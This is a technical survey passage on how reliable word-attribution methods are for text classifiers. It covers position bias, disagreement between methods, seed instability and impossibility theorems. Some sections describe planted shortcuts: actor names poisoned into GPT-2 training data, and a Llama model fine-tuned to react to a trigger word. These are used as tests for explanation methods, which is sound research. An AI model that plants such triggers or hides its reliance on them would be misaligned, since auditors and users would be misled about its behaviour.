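Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, used the opposite control, texts in which no word or position predicts the label. Each text has 20 tokens, for example a random sequence of full stops and commas, and is given a random label. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, ten times each on such data, and the classifiers performed at about chance level, as expected. They then recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first. If a method favoured no position, its top token would fall in each of the 20 positions equally often, and if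 it favoured no token, it would rank a comma first as often as a full stop.

Kamp and colleagues measure a preference as the distance between the actual distribution and an even one, from 0 for no difference to 1 for the largest possible. These are some of the distances for texts that contain the same punctuation marks in different random orders:

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
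|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Average of all six methods | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

With the newer model, the methods favoured particular positions less but particular tokens more. On sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient on ModernBERT heavily favoured the start of the text, with a distance of 0.66. Integrated gradients was more even across positions but favoured full stops. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the standard erasure scores, were close to zero for every method and did not show that the plain gradient had the strongest position preference.

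This is consistent with the gradient's success with planted tokens, because a strong signal can outweigh a bias toward the first position. When the signal is weak, the bias may determine which word gets the darkest colour. Unlike someone who planted the token, an auditor doesn't know whether the signal is strong or weak.

Kamp and colleagues attribute the preferences to the attribution methods because the data contain no signal. This conclusion is too strong, because a classifier trained on random labels still computes some function of its input, which may depend heavily on the first token. If it does, an attribution that favours the first token is faithful. The model's earlier training can also affect attributions. *GECOBench* (2024) found that gender biases left in BERT affected attributions even on texts designed to control for gender.

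The stronger evidence is that the methods disagree about the same trained model, so the model alone can't explain the disagreement. Kamp and colleagues found that, in all six combinations of dataset and model, the method that differed most from the others also had the least even distribution over positions. They suggest that an outlying explanation may be less reliable. But if most methods are fairly even, the least even one will naturally be the outlier, so this result is little help in judging which method is right.

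*Explanation Bias is a Product* also includes a test with real sentences. Each text had three sentences, which either all expressed a causal relation or all did not, and the classifiers had to tell the two kinds of text apart. The researchers presented each set of three sentences in all six orders, so a method with no position preference should have its top word in each position a third of the time. On BERT, the top word was somewhat more often in the last sentence, especially in texts without causal relations. On ModernBERT, the top words were mostly spread more evenly. The classifiers were almost always right in this test, so the preference isn't limited to models that have learned nothing.

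*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from a similar pattern. It computed gradient-based scores for the layers of four models that predict the next word. Scrambling the words hardly changed the importance of each position (the correlation was above 0.99), which the paper takes as evidence about the models' internal structure. But a position preference in the attribution method could produce the same result, so other methods would have to confirm this conclusion.

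### Which way a word pushes

The planted-token tests check whether a method finds the important words. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart et al., 2024) also tests whether the method correctly identifies which words count for a label and which count against it. It joins sentences with different labels into a "mosaic", for example two positive and two negative film-review sentences in random order. When a method explains the positive label, its positive scores should fall in the positive sentences and its negative scores in the negative ones. The TextFocus score is the share of the total attribution that falls where it should, after adjusting for sentence length. Random attributions score about 0.5.

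They tested three classifiers based on DistilBERT:

| Method | Short film-review sentences | Long film reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, mean | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The gradient's failure here may not conflict with its success on BERT, because Mariotti and colleagues averaged the gradient's entries, and averaging had also worked badly on planted tokens. The norm could not do well here either, since its scores are never negative.

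The right answer is also less certain in a mosaic. A favourable review may contain a critical sentence, and a faithful method then loses points for giving that sentence a negative score. Mariotti and colleagues reduce this problem by using only sentences that the classifier labels correctly. As a check, they ran integrated gradients on an untrained model, where it scored about 0.51, compared with 0.91 on the trained one.

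### Decoder models

BERT has 110 million parameters and reads text in both directions. Today's generative models are decoders, which read from left to right, and are usually far larger. The best method changed between the LSTM and BERT, so it may well change again for these decoders.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) comes closest to repeating the planted-token test on a decoder, though it uses GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Its shortcuts are also more realistic. The researchers inserted one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, changing about 0.3% of the training data. Accuracy on positive reviews then fell from 84% to 54% when they contained the name planted in negative reviews. Even a name that appeared in 0.1% of reviews, and with its usual label only 80% of the time, lowered accuracy on reviews with the opposite label by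 4 percentage points.

The researchers inserted either the "negative" actor's name (the shortcut) or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews. A good attribution method should give the shortcut a clearly higher absolute score than the random name. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. The researchers did not test the gradient's norm, the best method on BERT, in this experiment.

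Eshuijs and colleagues' own method, Head-based Token Attribution, matched LIME in separating the names and left a wider gap between the scores. It selects the attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer that move information between tokens) that push the output towards a label, then scores each token by how much label information those heads take from it. It needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, but by only 6 when the selected heads were switched off, which is good evidence that the shortcut depends on those heads. But Eshuijs and colleagues designed the method after studying this very shortcut, so the comparison favours it. They also warn that if a model gathers the meaning of a sentence at its final full stop, the method may highlight the full stop.

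With larger models, a shortcut can be in the prompt instead of the training data. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) planted trigger words in a prompt's worked examples, then masked each word and measured the change in performance. The trigger words had high importance scores. *XAI-Units* (2025) set a stricter test by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contains "Bumfuzzle". An attribution method scores well if it gives the trigger a large share of the attribution.

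Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, tested larger decoders, including GPT-J and Qwen2.5. They put an irrelevant story before a science passage, asked a question about the science and checked which part received more attribution. Integrated gradients scored below zero on all four models, which would mean that it gave more attribution to the story. These numbers deserve little weight, because HETA scored as high as 5.10 on a measure that, as defined, cannot exceed 1 for a method that gives no negative attributions. The test also depends on the models taking the answer from the passage, but a model may have learned in training that photosynthesis happens in leaves.

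## Do explanations stay the same when the prediction does not change?

Without a planted token, nobody knows the right scores for a text, but researchers can still check whether the scores stay the same when the prediction does. The scores often change from one attribution method to another, after small edits to the text, and between models that differ only in the random numbers used in training. Some of these changes are errors, while others correctly reflect a difference in the question, the text or the model.

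### Different methods, one prediction

Methods can disagree sharply. For one film review, the gradient's L2 norm ranked the token "eastwood" highest, while gradient times input ranked it lowest. Bastings and colleagues show that LIME also ranked it lowest.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how common such conflicts are. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They then compared six methods on an LSTM that sorts news sentences by topic. LIME's word rankings correlated with those of other methods at 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's at 0.2 to 0.4. The gradient methods agreed better with one another.

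Rank agreement, a stricter measure, is the fraction of the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical text, that two methods rank in exactly the same place. For most pairs of methods, it was below 0.1. Krishna and colleagues read this as disagreement on over 90% of the top words, which overstates the disagreement. If one method puts a new word first and moves the others down a place, the two lists still share ten of their 11 words, but rank agreement is zero. Plain gradients and gradient times input, for instance, shared 61% of their top words.

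Attribution methods seem to agree less on transformers. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Over five datasets, τ averaged 0.43 for an LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. A τ of 0.11 means that two methods rank about 55% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. But some of this disagreement concerns words that hardly matter, since τ counts swapping "and" with "the" as much as swapping "excellent" with "rude".

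Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement between methods is not a test of quality, because several rankings may be equally faithful. If two words together create a contradiction, there may be no fact about which one matters more. Sarpong and Commey hold that the choice of which of two methods is correct usually depends on which assumptions one prefers.

For "eastwood", that is at least partly right. Suppose a token's gradient is (3, −4) and its embedding is (−1, 1). The gradient's L2 norm is 5, which is large, while gradient times input is −3 − 4 = −7, which is strongly negative. The two methods can therefore rank the same token first and last without contradicting each other, because the output can be very sensitive to a token that counts against the label.

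Disagreement is an error when two calculations are supposed to estimate the same quantity, as two runs of KernelSHAP on one prediction are. A method is also wrong when it misses a word that the model is known to use, as averaging the gradient's entries often did with planted tokens. A developer looking for shortcuts has a specific question in mind, so such a miss can't be excused by saying that the right explanation depends on the question.

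People who use these methods have no settled way to tell the cases apart. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of explanations for predictions about whether defendants would reoffend, and asked which they would rely on when the two conflicted. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Replacing "eastwood" with another name and running the classifier again would be more informative.

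### Is attention an explanation?

Agreement between methods was also central to a dispute about attention weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights in LSTM classifiers correlated only modestly with gradient and leave-one-out scores (a τ of about 0.37 and 0.30 on long film reviews), and that very different weights could give the same prediction. In one negative review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention can be one explanation without being the only one, and that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights text by text instead of finding a model that would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such models, the alternative weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's, and less useful than the original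 weights to a simple classifier that reads each word without its neighbours. On long film reviews, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. So the original weights mark words that are relevant to the task, though this doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words for a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the evidence on correlation convincing, but Neely and colleagues' results weaken it. On DistilBERT, the other methods agreed with attention slightly more (0.17) than with one another (0.11), so low agreement is no reason to single out attention. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, concluded from their own experiments that attention is a noisy guide to importance, which seems fair.

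Attention scores can also be too stable. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compares how a method ranks the words of the same text for different labels. For raw attention and for attention rollout, which combines the weights across layers, the correlation between rankings was close to 1. A heat map that barely changes with the label can't show why the model preferred one label to another. But a high correlation is not always a fault. When there are only two labels, their probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients are equal and opposite, and the gradient's norm ranks the words identically for both.

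### A question reduced to "did"

If low-scored words don't matter, deleting them should leave the words that support the prediction. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* with a procedure they call input reduction. It scores every word by gradient times input, deletes the lowest-scored word, then rescores the remaining words and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. To find the shortest possible texts, they also tried deleting other low-scored words, up to five candidates at each step.

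They applied it to three models from before BERT. One answered questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), one did natural language inference (SNLI) and one answered questions about pictures (VQA). The procedure shortened only the question, or the second sentence in SNLI, and left the paragraph, first sentence or picture intact.

In one SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. The model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cut the question to "did", the model gave the same answer and its confidence rose to 0.91.

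This was not a freak case. The average length after reduction was 2.3 tokens on SQuAD, 1.5 on SNLI and 2.3 on VQA. The models' accuracy on the fragments was the same as on the full texts, by construction, while people did much worse on most of them:

| Task | Human accuracy, full text | Human accuracy, fragment |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4% | 27.7% |
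| SNLI, neither | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, second sentence contradicts the first | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% |

The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers. When people had to choose between these fragments and equally short ones made by deleting words at random, they split almost evenly.

### Is the model at fault?

Feng and colleagues mostly blame the models. Their best example is the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The paragraph gives practice grounds for two teams, so without "Broncos" the question has no single answer. Yet "Broncos" had the lowest score of any word, and deleting it left the model's confidence at about 0.9. The low score was correct because the model barely used the team's name, so a heat map that highlighted "Broncos" would have been wrong, even though it would have looked more plausible.

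The human results fit this defence. A fragment that people can't answer from is implausible as an explanation, but it can still be faithful. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 of the SNLI fragments to a second model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. The fragments meant nothing to people but evidently contained something that both models had learned to use. In the Tesla case, the model may have picked the most likely answer from the paragraph and largely ignored the question. That would be a reasonable way to guess, but it wouldn't justify a confidence of 0.91.

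The defence works less well after the first deletion. A leave-one-out score measures the effect of deleting one word while keeping the others, so a heat map with ten pale words doesn't show that all ten can be deleted together, though it is easy to read it that way. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that leave-one-out would miss a problem that appears only after several deletions. The fragments are also out-of-distribution inputs, and the models weren't trained to be unsure about a one-word question.

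Feng and colleagues therefore trained the models further to be unsure. They generated fragments of the training texts and maximised

Σ log N(y | x) + λ Σ H(N(· | x̃)).

The first sum rewards the right label y on full texts x. In the second, H is the entropy of the model's output on a fragment x̃, and λ sets the weight on the fragments. Entropy is highest when every answer is equally likely. Training with this objective hardly changed accuracy on full texts, but the fragments left by input reduction grew to 5.0 tokens on SQuAD, 2.2 on SNLI and 2.9 on VQA. Input reduction now shortened the Tesla question to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52.

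Training that penalises confidence on short fragments almost guarantees longer ones, and people naturally do better with more words. Comparing the reduced versions with random fragments of equal length is therefore a better test. With this training, people's preference for the reduced version rose from 54% to 63% on SQuAD. It rose from 42% to 51%, about chance, on SNLI pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, and did not change on VQA. The training clearly helped on one task, but like other kinds of retraining, it doesn't help someone auditing the original model.

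### Scores that jump while the output stands still

Feng and colleagues also found an effect they call second-order sensitivity. For a question about which company won free advertisement, leave-one-out ranked "advertisement" as the most important word at one step. After they deleted only the least important word, "advertisement" ranked lowest.

Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the embeddings, and H the matrix of second derivatives. A small change δ to the embeddings changes the output by about g · δ and the gradient by about Hδ. The first change can be tiny while the second is large, so a heat map built from gradients can shift even though the prediction stays the same.

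The toy function min(1, a + b) shows the same effect with whole words. When both words of praise are present, each has a leave-one-out score of 0. Deleting one leaves the output at 1 but raises the other's score from 0 to 1. Both scores are correct for their texts. For any pair of words, deleting one changes the other's leave-one-out score by their interaction with the sign reversed, and the interaction here is −1. A heat map that shifts after an edit that leaves the prediction unchanged is therefore often a sign that words interact.

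### Same labels, different seeds

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers on top of BERT or a similar model. The two predicted the same label for the vast majority of texts. On those texts, Zafar and colleagues compared the top quarter of the tokens by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either. They also compared the first classifier with an "untrained" one, whose top layers had random weights. These are averages over four datasets and four kinds of model:

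| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and "untrained" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 68% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

A similarity of 56% means the lists share roughly 72% of their tokens. Two users of equally accurate classifiers would therefore see some different words highlighted in the same text.

The right-hand column overstates the problem with gradients, because the "untrained" classifier kept the first classifier's encoder, the large pretrained part that does most of the processing. In that respect, it was more like the first classifier than the second trained one was. Still, a gradient heat map that changes little when the layers that make the decision are randomised can't reveal much about the decision.

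Zafar and colleagues regard the trained pairs as nearly "functionally equivalent" and expect equivalent models to get the same explanation. But integrated gradients guarantees identical scores only for networks that give identical outputs on every input, and agreeing on the labels of most test texts is a much weaker condition. One classifier may rate the lobster review a star lower because of "rude" and another because of "but". Even though they agree on this review and most others, a faithful method should give them different attribution scores. Zafar and colleagues suggest redundancy as a cause of differing explanations, since a favourable review usually contains several words of praise and a model can rely on any of them.

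Giving similar attributions across models does not by itself show that a method is faithful, though this is a common argument for new methods. A method that always highlighted the first word would be perfectly consistent. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compares attributions across ten BERT models with different starting weights. Its method, ALTI, gave more similar results across the ten than gradient methods did, which the paper describes as robustness. If the ten models rely on different words, the greater similarity is a defect.

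Scoring sentences instead of tokens helps for a better reason. In one comparison of two such classifiers, *More Than Words* (2021) found that the top quarter of sentences was identical for 53% of texts. Sentence scores were more stable than token scores in most of its tests, though not on every dataset. Two classifiers that rely on different words of praise in the same sentence will both give that sentence a high score.

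Differences between seeds are accidental, but Sarpong and Commey note that people can also deliberately build a model whose attributions are misleading while its predictions barely change.

### No single ranking fits every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned the problem of differing models into a theorem. Write φⱼ(f) for the importance of feature j in model f. They consider three properties of a ranking:

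- It is faithful to f if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair in order. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two of the models order some pair of features in opposite ways. Suppose "rude" matters more than "but" in model f, and "but" matters more than "rude" in model f′. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say "rude". If it is stable, it also puts "rude" first for f′. To be faithful to f′, however, it must put "but" first, which is a contradiction. Putting "but" first leads to the same contradiction for f.

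The proof assumes only that the two conflicting models exist, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. Correlation is the reason to expect such models, because when two features carry much the same information, training can settle on either. The paper claims that this must happen for any positive correlation if the training procedure has no built-in bias toward either feature. Its argument also assumes that swapping the two features in the data would change nothing.

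The experiments support this. In a set of loan records, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was much more important and their order of importance was stable. Two size measurements in a breast-cancer dataset had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order differed in almost half of the comparisons between retrained models. Of 77 public datasets, 52 had at least one pair of correlated features whose order changed in more than 10% of models.

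Those datasets are mostly tables of numbers, and φ is a feature's average importance over many cases. For text, Caraker and colleagues offer only what they call preliminary evidence, from attention scores in DistilBERT. Across five fine-tuning seeds, 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs were unstable. "Not" and "bad" had a flip rate of 40%, but if the rate counts disagreements between pairs of models, one model differing from the other four is enough to produce that figure.

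The theorem also takes the scores φ as given, so a ranking counts as faithful if it matches the scores, even if the scores misdescribe the model. The theorem therefore limits the use of one ranking for many models, whereas the theorem on complete and linear methods concerns explanations of a single model. An auditor who examines one deployed classifier doesn't need stability, but a researcher who wants to know which words generally signal a bad review does, because another seed might reverse the finding.

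For that researcher, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many retrained models and reporting a tie where the order remains unclear. On the two breast-cancer measurements, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from 45% to 30%. The reported rate for averages of 50 models is zero, but the experiment had only 50 models, so there was probably only one such average to compare. Averaged scores also describe the group of models rather than any single one. If half of the retrained classifiers rely on "but" and half on "rude", a tie is accurate for the group but wrong for the classifier that rated the lobster review.

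## Can word scores predict what the model would do on a changed text?

A reader who sees "rude" in dark red on the lobster review will probably conclude that the classifier would have given a higher rating if the waiter had been friendly. People read scores this way in other fields too. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results.

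A word's score compares the model's output on the original text with its output on a baseline, but the changed text is a third input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods don't by themselves justify conclusions about that third input. Unless users know something more about the model, they can't be sure of predicting its output better than a random guess would.

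### One score, two behaviours

Take a model with a single numerical input x, and explain its output at x = 1 against a baseline of 0. Completeness requires the scores to add up to f(1) − f(0). There is only one score, so every complete method must give this answer. Now compare two models:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x².

Both f and g output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so x gets a score of 1 in both. At x = 1.1, just beyond the input, f has risen to 1.1 and g has fallen to 0.88. Someone who knows only the score can't tell whether raising x would raise or lower the output.

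Two models can also have different scores even though they behave identically near the input. If we change f only below x = 0.5, so that it starts at 3 and falls in a straight line until it rejoins the original at x = 0.5, the score becomes 1 − 3 = −2, although nothing has changed near x = 1. If it starts at 1 instead, the score is 0, although the output still rises with x near x = 1. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that raising the input lowers the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the input has no effect.

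The same thing can happen in the lobster review. Suppose two classifiers predict these ratings, depending on what stands before "waiter":

| Before "waiter" | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A mask | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| "rude" | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| "friendly" | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The second classifier takes half a star off for any adjective that describes the waiter. If the rest of the review adds its own separate contribution, SHAP and integrated gradients both give "rude" a score of −0.5 in both classifiers, because neither method runs the model on "friendly". The score correctly measures the effect of "rude" compared with a mask, but it doesn't measure the effect of replacing "rude" with praise.

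### From one feature to a theorem

With several features, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so the theorem also requires linearity. Suppose a model adds up separate functions of its features, f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p). An attribution method is linear, in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense, if feature j gets the same score in this model as it would from f_j alone. Together, completeness and linearity fix the score of each feature j in such a model at f_j(x_j) minus the average of f_j over the baseline, which may be one input or many.

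SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear. Leave-one-out is not complete, but with a fixed filler it gives the same scores as they do in an additive model, so the argument applies to it too.

The theorem also assumes that the user can't rule out too many models in advance. The class of possible models must include, for any model's behaviour near the input, one that behaves the same way there and continues in straight lines further out, at whatever slope is needed. Bilodeau and colleagues call this a mild condition because neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions. Linear models don't meet it, because their slope near the input determines their output everywhere. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

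The proof generalises the trick of changing f below 0.5 to show that every score is compatible with every behaviour near the input. It constructs an additive model with any chosen behaviour there, then adjusts the part on the baseline's side to produce any chosen score.

To show what this means for a user, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a statistical test. The user looks at the scores and says whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased. Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right among models whose output rises, and sensitivity is the lowest chance among models whose output falls. By the construction above, there is a rising model and a falling model with the same scores. If the user answers "falls" with probability q on seeing those scores, the answer is right with probability 1 − q for the rising model and q for the falling one. Therefore

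specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0, so both total 1. No way of reading the word scores guarantees a higher total. The same limit applies to predicting whether the model reacts to a feature at all.

This is a worst-case standard. Bilodeau and colleagues defend it by noting that ordinary significance tests must also control their error rate under every possibility the null hypothesis allows. The standard suits an auditor, who may be examining a company with something to hide, better than a developer who has no reason to expect an awkwardly built model.

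Sarpong and Commey describe the result differently, as showing that no attribution method can have a small set of desirable properties at once. But SHAP and integrated gradients do have both properties, and the problem follows from having them.

The proof covers features that vary continuously, such as income or the numbers in an embedding. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, though they don't give that proof. A gap in a text seems to qualify, since any of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens could fill it.

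### Experiments on tables and images

Ordinary training might still produce models for which the scores are a good guide. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the origins of wines, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset from different random seeds and took 20 test cases. For each case, they shifted one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and ran the network on 20 altered copies to establish whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output reacts more strongly to this feature than to 80% of features.

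SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tabular datasets, simpler methods did much better: the plain gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. On images, every method performed close to guessing. The image classifiers were 80 to 99% accurate, so poor training can't be the reason.

Part of the failure probably comes from how the scores were interpreted in the experiment. For the first question, a high score was taken to mean that the feature should be raised, which can be wrong even for a linear model. Suppose a lender's model outputs twice the applicant's income in thousands, the average income is 50 and this applicant earns 40. The SHAP score is 2 × (40 − 50) = −20 because the low income counts against the applicant, yet a higher income would help. A user who knows the average can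 divide −20 by the applicant's difference from it, −10, to get the correct slope of 2.

The experiment didn't make this correction, which may be why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. A feature's value can't be below its minimum, so with that baseline, the score in a linear model has the same sign as the slope. Still, Bilodeau and colleagues took their interpretation of the scores from published applications, so the experiment tests a mistake that people make in practice.

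### Running the model instead

Anyone with access to the model can skip the scores and run it on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse the simplest version, which tries n random changes to a set of p features and reports a reaction if the output ever moves. It never raises a false alarm. If the output can't change faster than some rate L, the chance of detecting a reaction of size ε to changes of up to δ is

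1 − (1 − (2ε / Lδ)^p)^n.

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the fraction 2ε / Lδ is 0.4. With one feature, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. With ten features changing together, the fraction becomes 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, so a 90% chance of detection takes about 22,000 runs. With twenty features, the same chance takes over 200 million runs. The formula also assumes that the reaction doesn't peak at the edge of the range, where it would be harder to find. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no strategy for choosing the runs can do much better in the worst case.

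Searching for any change to a long text that might alter the output is therefore infeasible, but testing one specific change is far easier. To find out what praise for the waiter would do, the restaurant's owner only has to run the model once more, on "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". A SHAP heat map of the original review takes many more runs and doesn't answer the question. But somebody has to write the changed review, and the result holds only for that review. Someone who receives an explanation without access to the model, such as a rejected loan applicant, can't run this test.

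### When a score is enough

The theorem does not count against scores that only split one prediction into contributions from its features, which is how Sarpong and Commey define attribution. In this narrower sense, the −0.5 for "rude" is correct for both classifiers in the table.

Very small changes are another exception. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always detects whether the output reacts to a feature if the changes are small enough, while complete and linear methods can still fail. At x = 1, for example, the gradients of f and g are 1 and −1, which correctly predicts that f rises and g falls as x increases slightly. This helps little with text, because no other word's embedding is arbitrarily close to that of "rude".

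For larger changes, gradients have the same problem as SHAP. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible. The gradient of a linear function is informative because it determines the whole function. But if the function can also have ripples too small to matter to the outputs, its gradient at any one point could be almost anything. To make the gradient informative, it isn't enough to limit how steep the function can be, because the user must also know that the slope changes slowly. SHAP is informative about decision trees only if their depth is limited. When explanations are uninformative, collecting any finite number of them doesn't help.

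How much a user can learn from a score therefore depends on what they already know about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues consider, for example, models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, and show that the score at x = 1 can have the wrong sign for more than a quarter of them. If n = 2 and the baseline is equally often −0.9 and 0.9, the score is 0.19a − 1 and the true slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and about 5.3, which happens 31% of the time. A user who knows the formula can still work out a from the score and get the slope exactly right, but nobody has such a formula for a language model.

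However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features. It recommends scoring groups instead.

Some conclusions are safe when they rest on many scores computed on the right inputs. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) ask when a feature with low SHAP scores throughout a dataset is irrelevant to the model. They construct a function that clearly depends on a feature even though the feature's score is zero on every possible data point. The score can be zero because SHAP also runs the model on unrealistic combinations of features, and the function's values there can cancel the feature's effect. To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data separately and compute the scores on the shuffled rows. They prove that if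 the average absolute score is still small, ignoring the feature hardly changes the model's output.

The guarantee holds, and for tables it takes only a few lines of code. But in a table of reviews with one column per word position, shuffling would take the first word from one review, the second from another, and so on. The guarantee would then depend on how the classifier handles incoherent text. It also covers only features that don't matter, so it can't show which way the rating would move if the review called the waiter friendly.

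### Forecasts for real texts

Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future work, and Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments include neither. The best evidence that word scores can beat guessing on text comes from *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021), which used a RoBERTa model that answers questions about passages. One question depended on whether two films were both documentaries. The model correctly answered yes, and integrated gradients gave high scores to both occurrences of "documentary". But when Ye and colleagues changed either or both to "romance", the model still answered yes.

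They made such swaps for 50 yes-or-no questions. For each, they added up the original scores of the words to be swapped and predicted that the answer would change if the total exceeded a threshold:

| Basis for the forecast | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52% | – |
| The model's confidence | 64% | 49.8% |
| LIME | 72% | 73.6% |
| SHAP | 72% | 70.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 72% | 75.2% |
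| Scores for pairs of words | 84% | 87.9% |

The accuracies are inflated because Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best result on the same 50 questions. The model's confidence reached 64% accuracy this way, but its AUC was no better than chance. AUC is the probability that a question whose answer changed ranks above one whose answer didn't, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The word scores had AUCs well above 50%. On a larger set of 276 questions, which tested whether misleading sentences would change the answer, their AUCs were lower, at 61 to 68%.

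This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only a guarantee that scores will forecast better than guessing. The scores were informative about this trained model and these swaps, but they were far from reliable. The better results for pairs suggest that single-word scores leave out how the model matches the question to the passage. Reordering the paragraphs also often changed the answer, and Ye and colleagues say that current attribution methods can't indicate this.

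Word scores seem less useful to people than to a rule with a well-chosen threshold. In the user tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), LIME clearly helped people predict a model's behaviour on tabular data, but showed no clear benefit on text. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave people the more active task of editing hotel reviews to change a BERT classifier's verdict on whether each review was genuine or fake, without changing the experience it described. About 25 participants per group practised with highlighted words and then worked on new reviews without highlights.

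On the new reviews, participants who had practised without explanations changed the verdict 12.4% of the time. The figure was 13.6% after practice with integrated gradients and 7.7% after practice with LIME, and neither difference was statistically significant. While the highlights were visible, integrated gradients raised the rate from 15.0% to 23.6%. Participants apparently used the highlights to decide where to edit a review, but learned little from them that they could use on new reviews.

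Another group did much better, with 31.6% on the new reviews. Arora and colleagues showed this group highlights from a linear model, along with the 20 words it weighted most heavily for each label. They had trained that model to reproduce BERT's predictions on about 13,700 other hotel reviews, whereas LIME fits one to BERT's outputs on copies of a single review with words removed.

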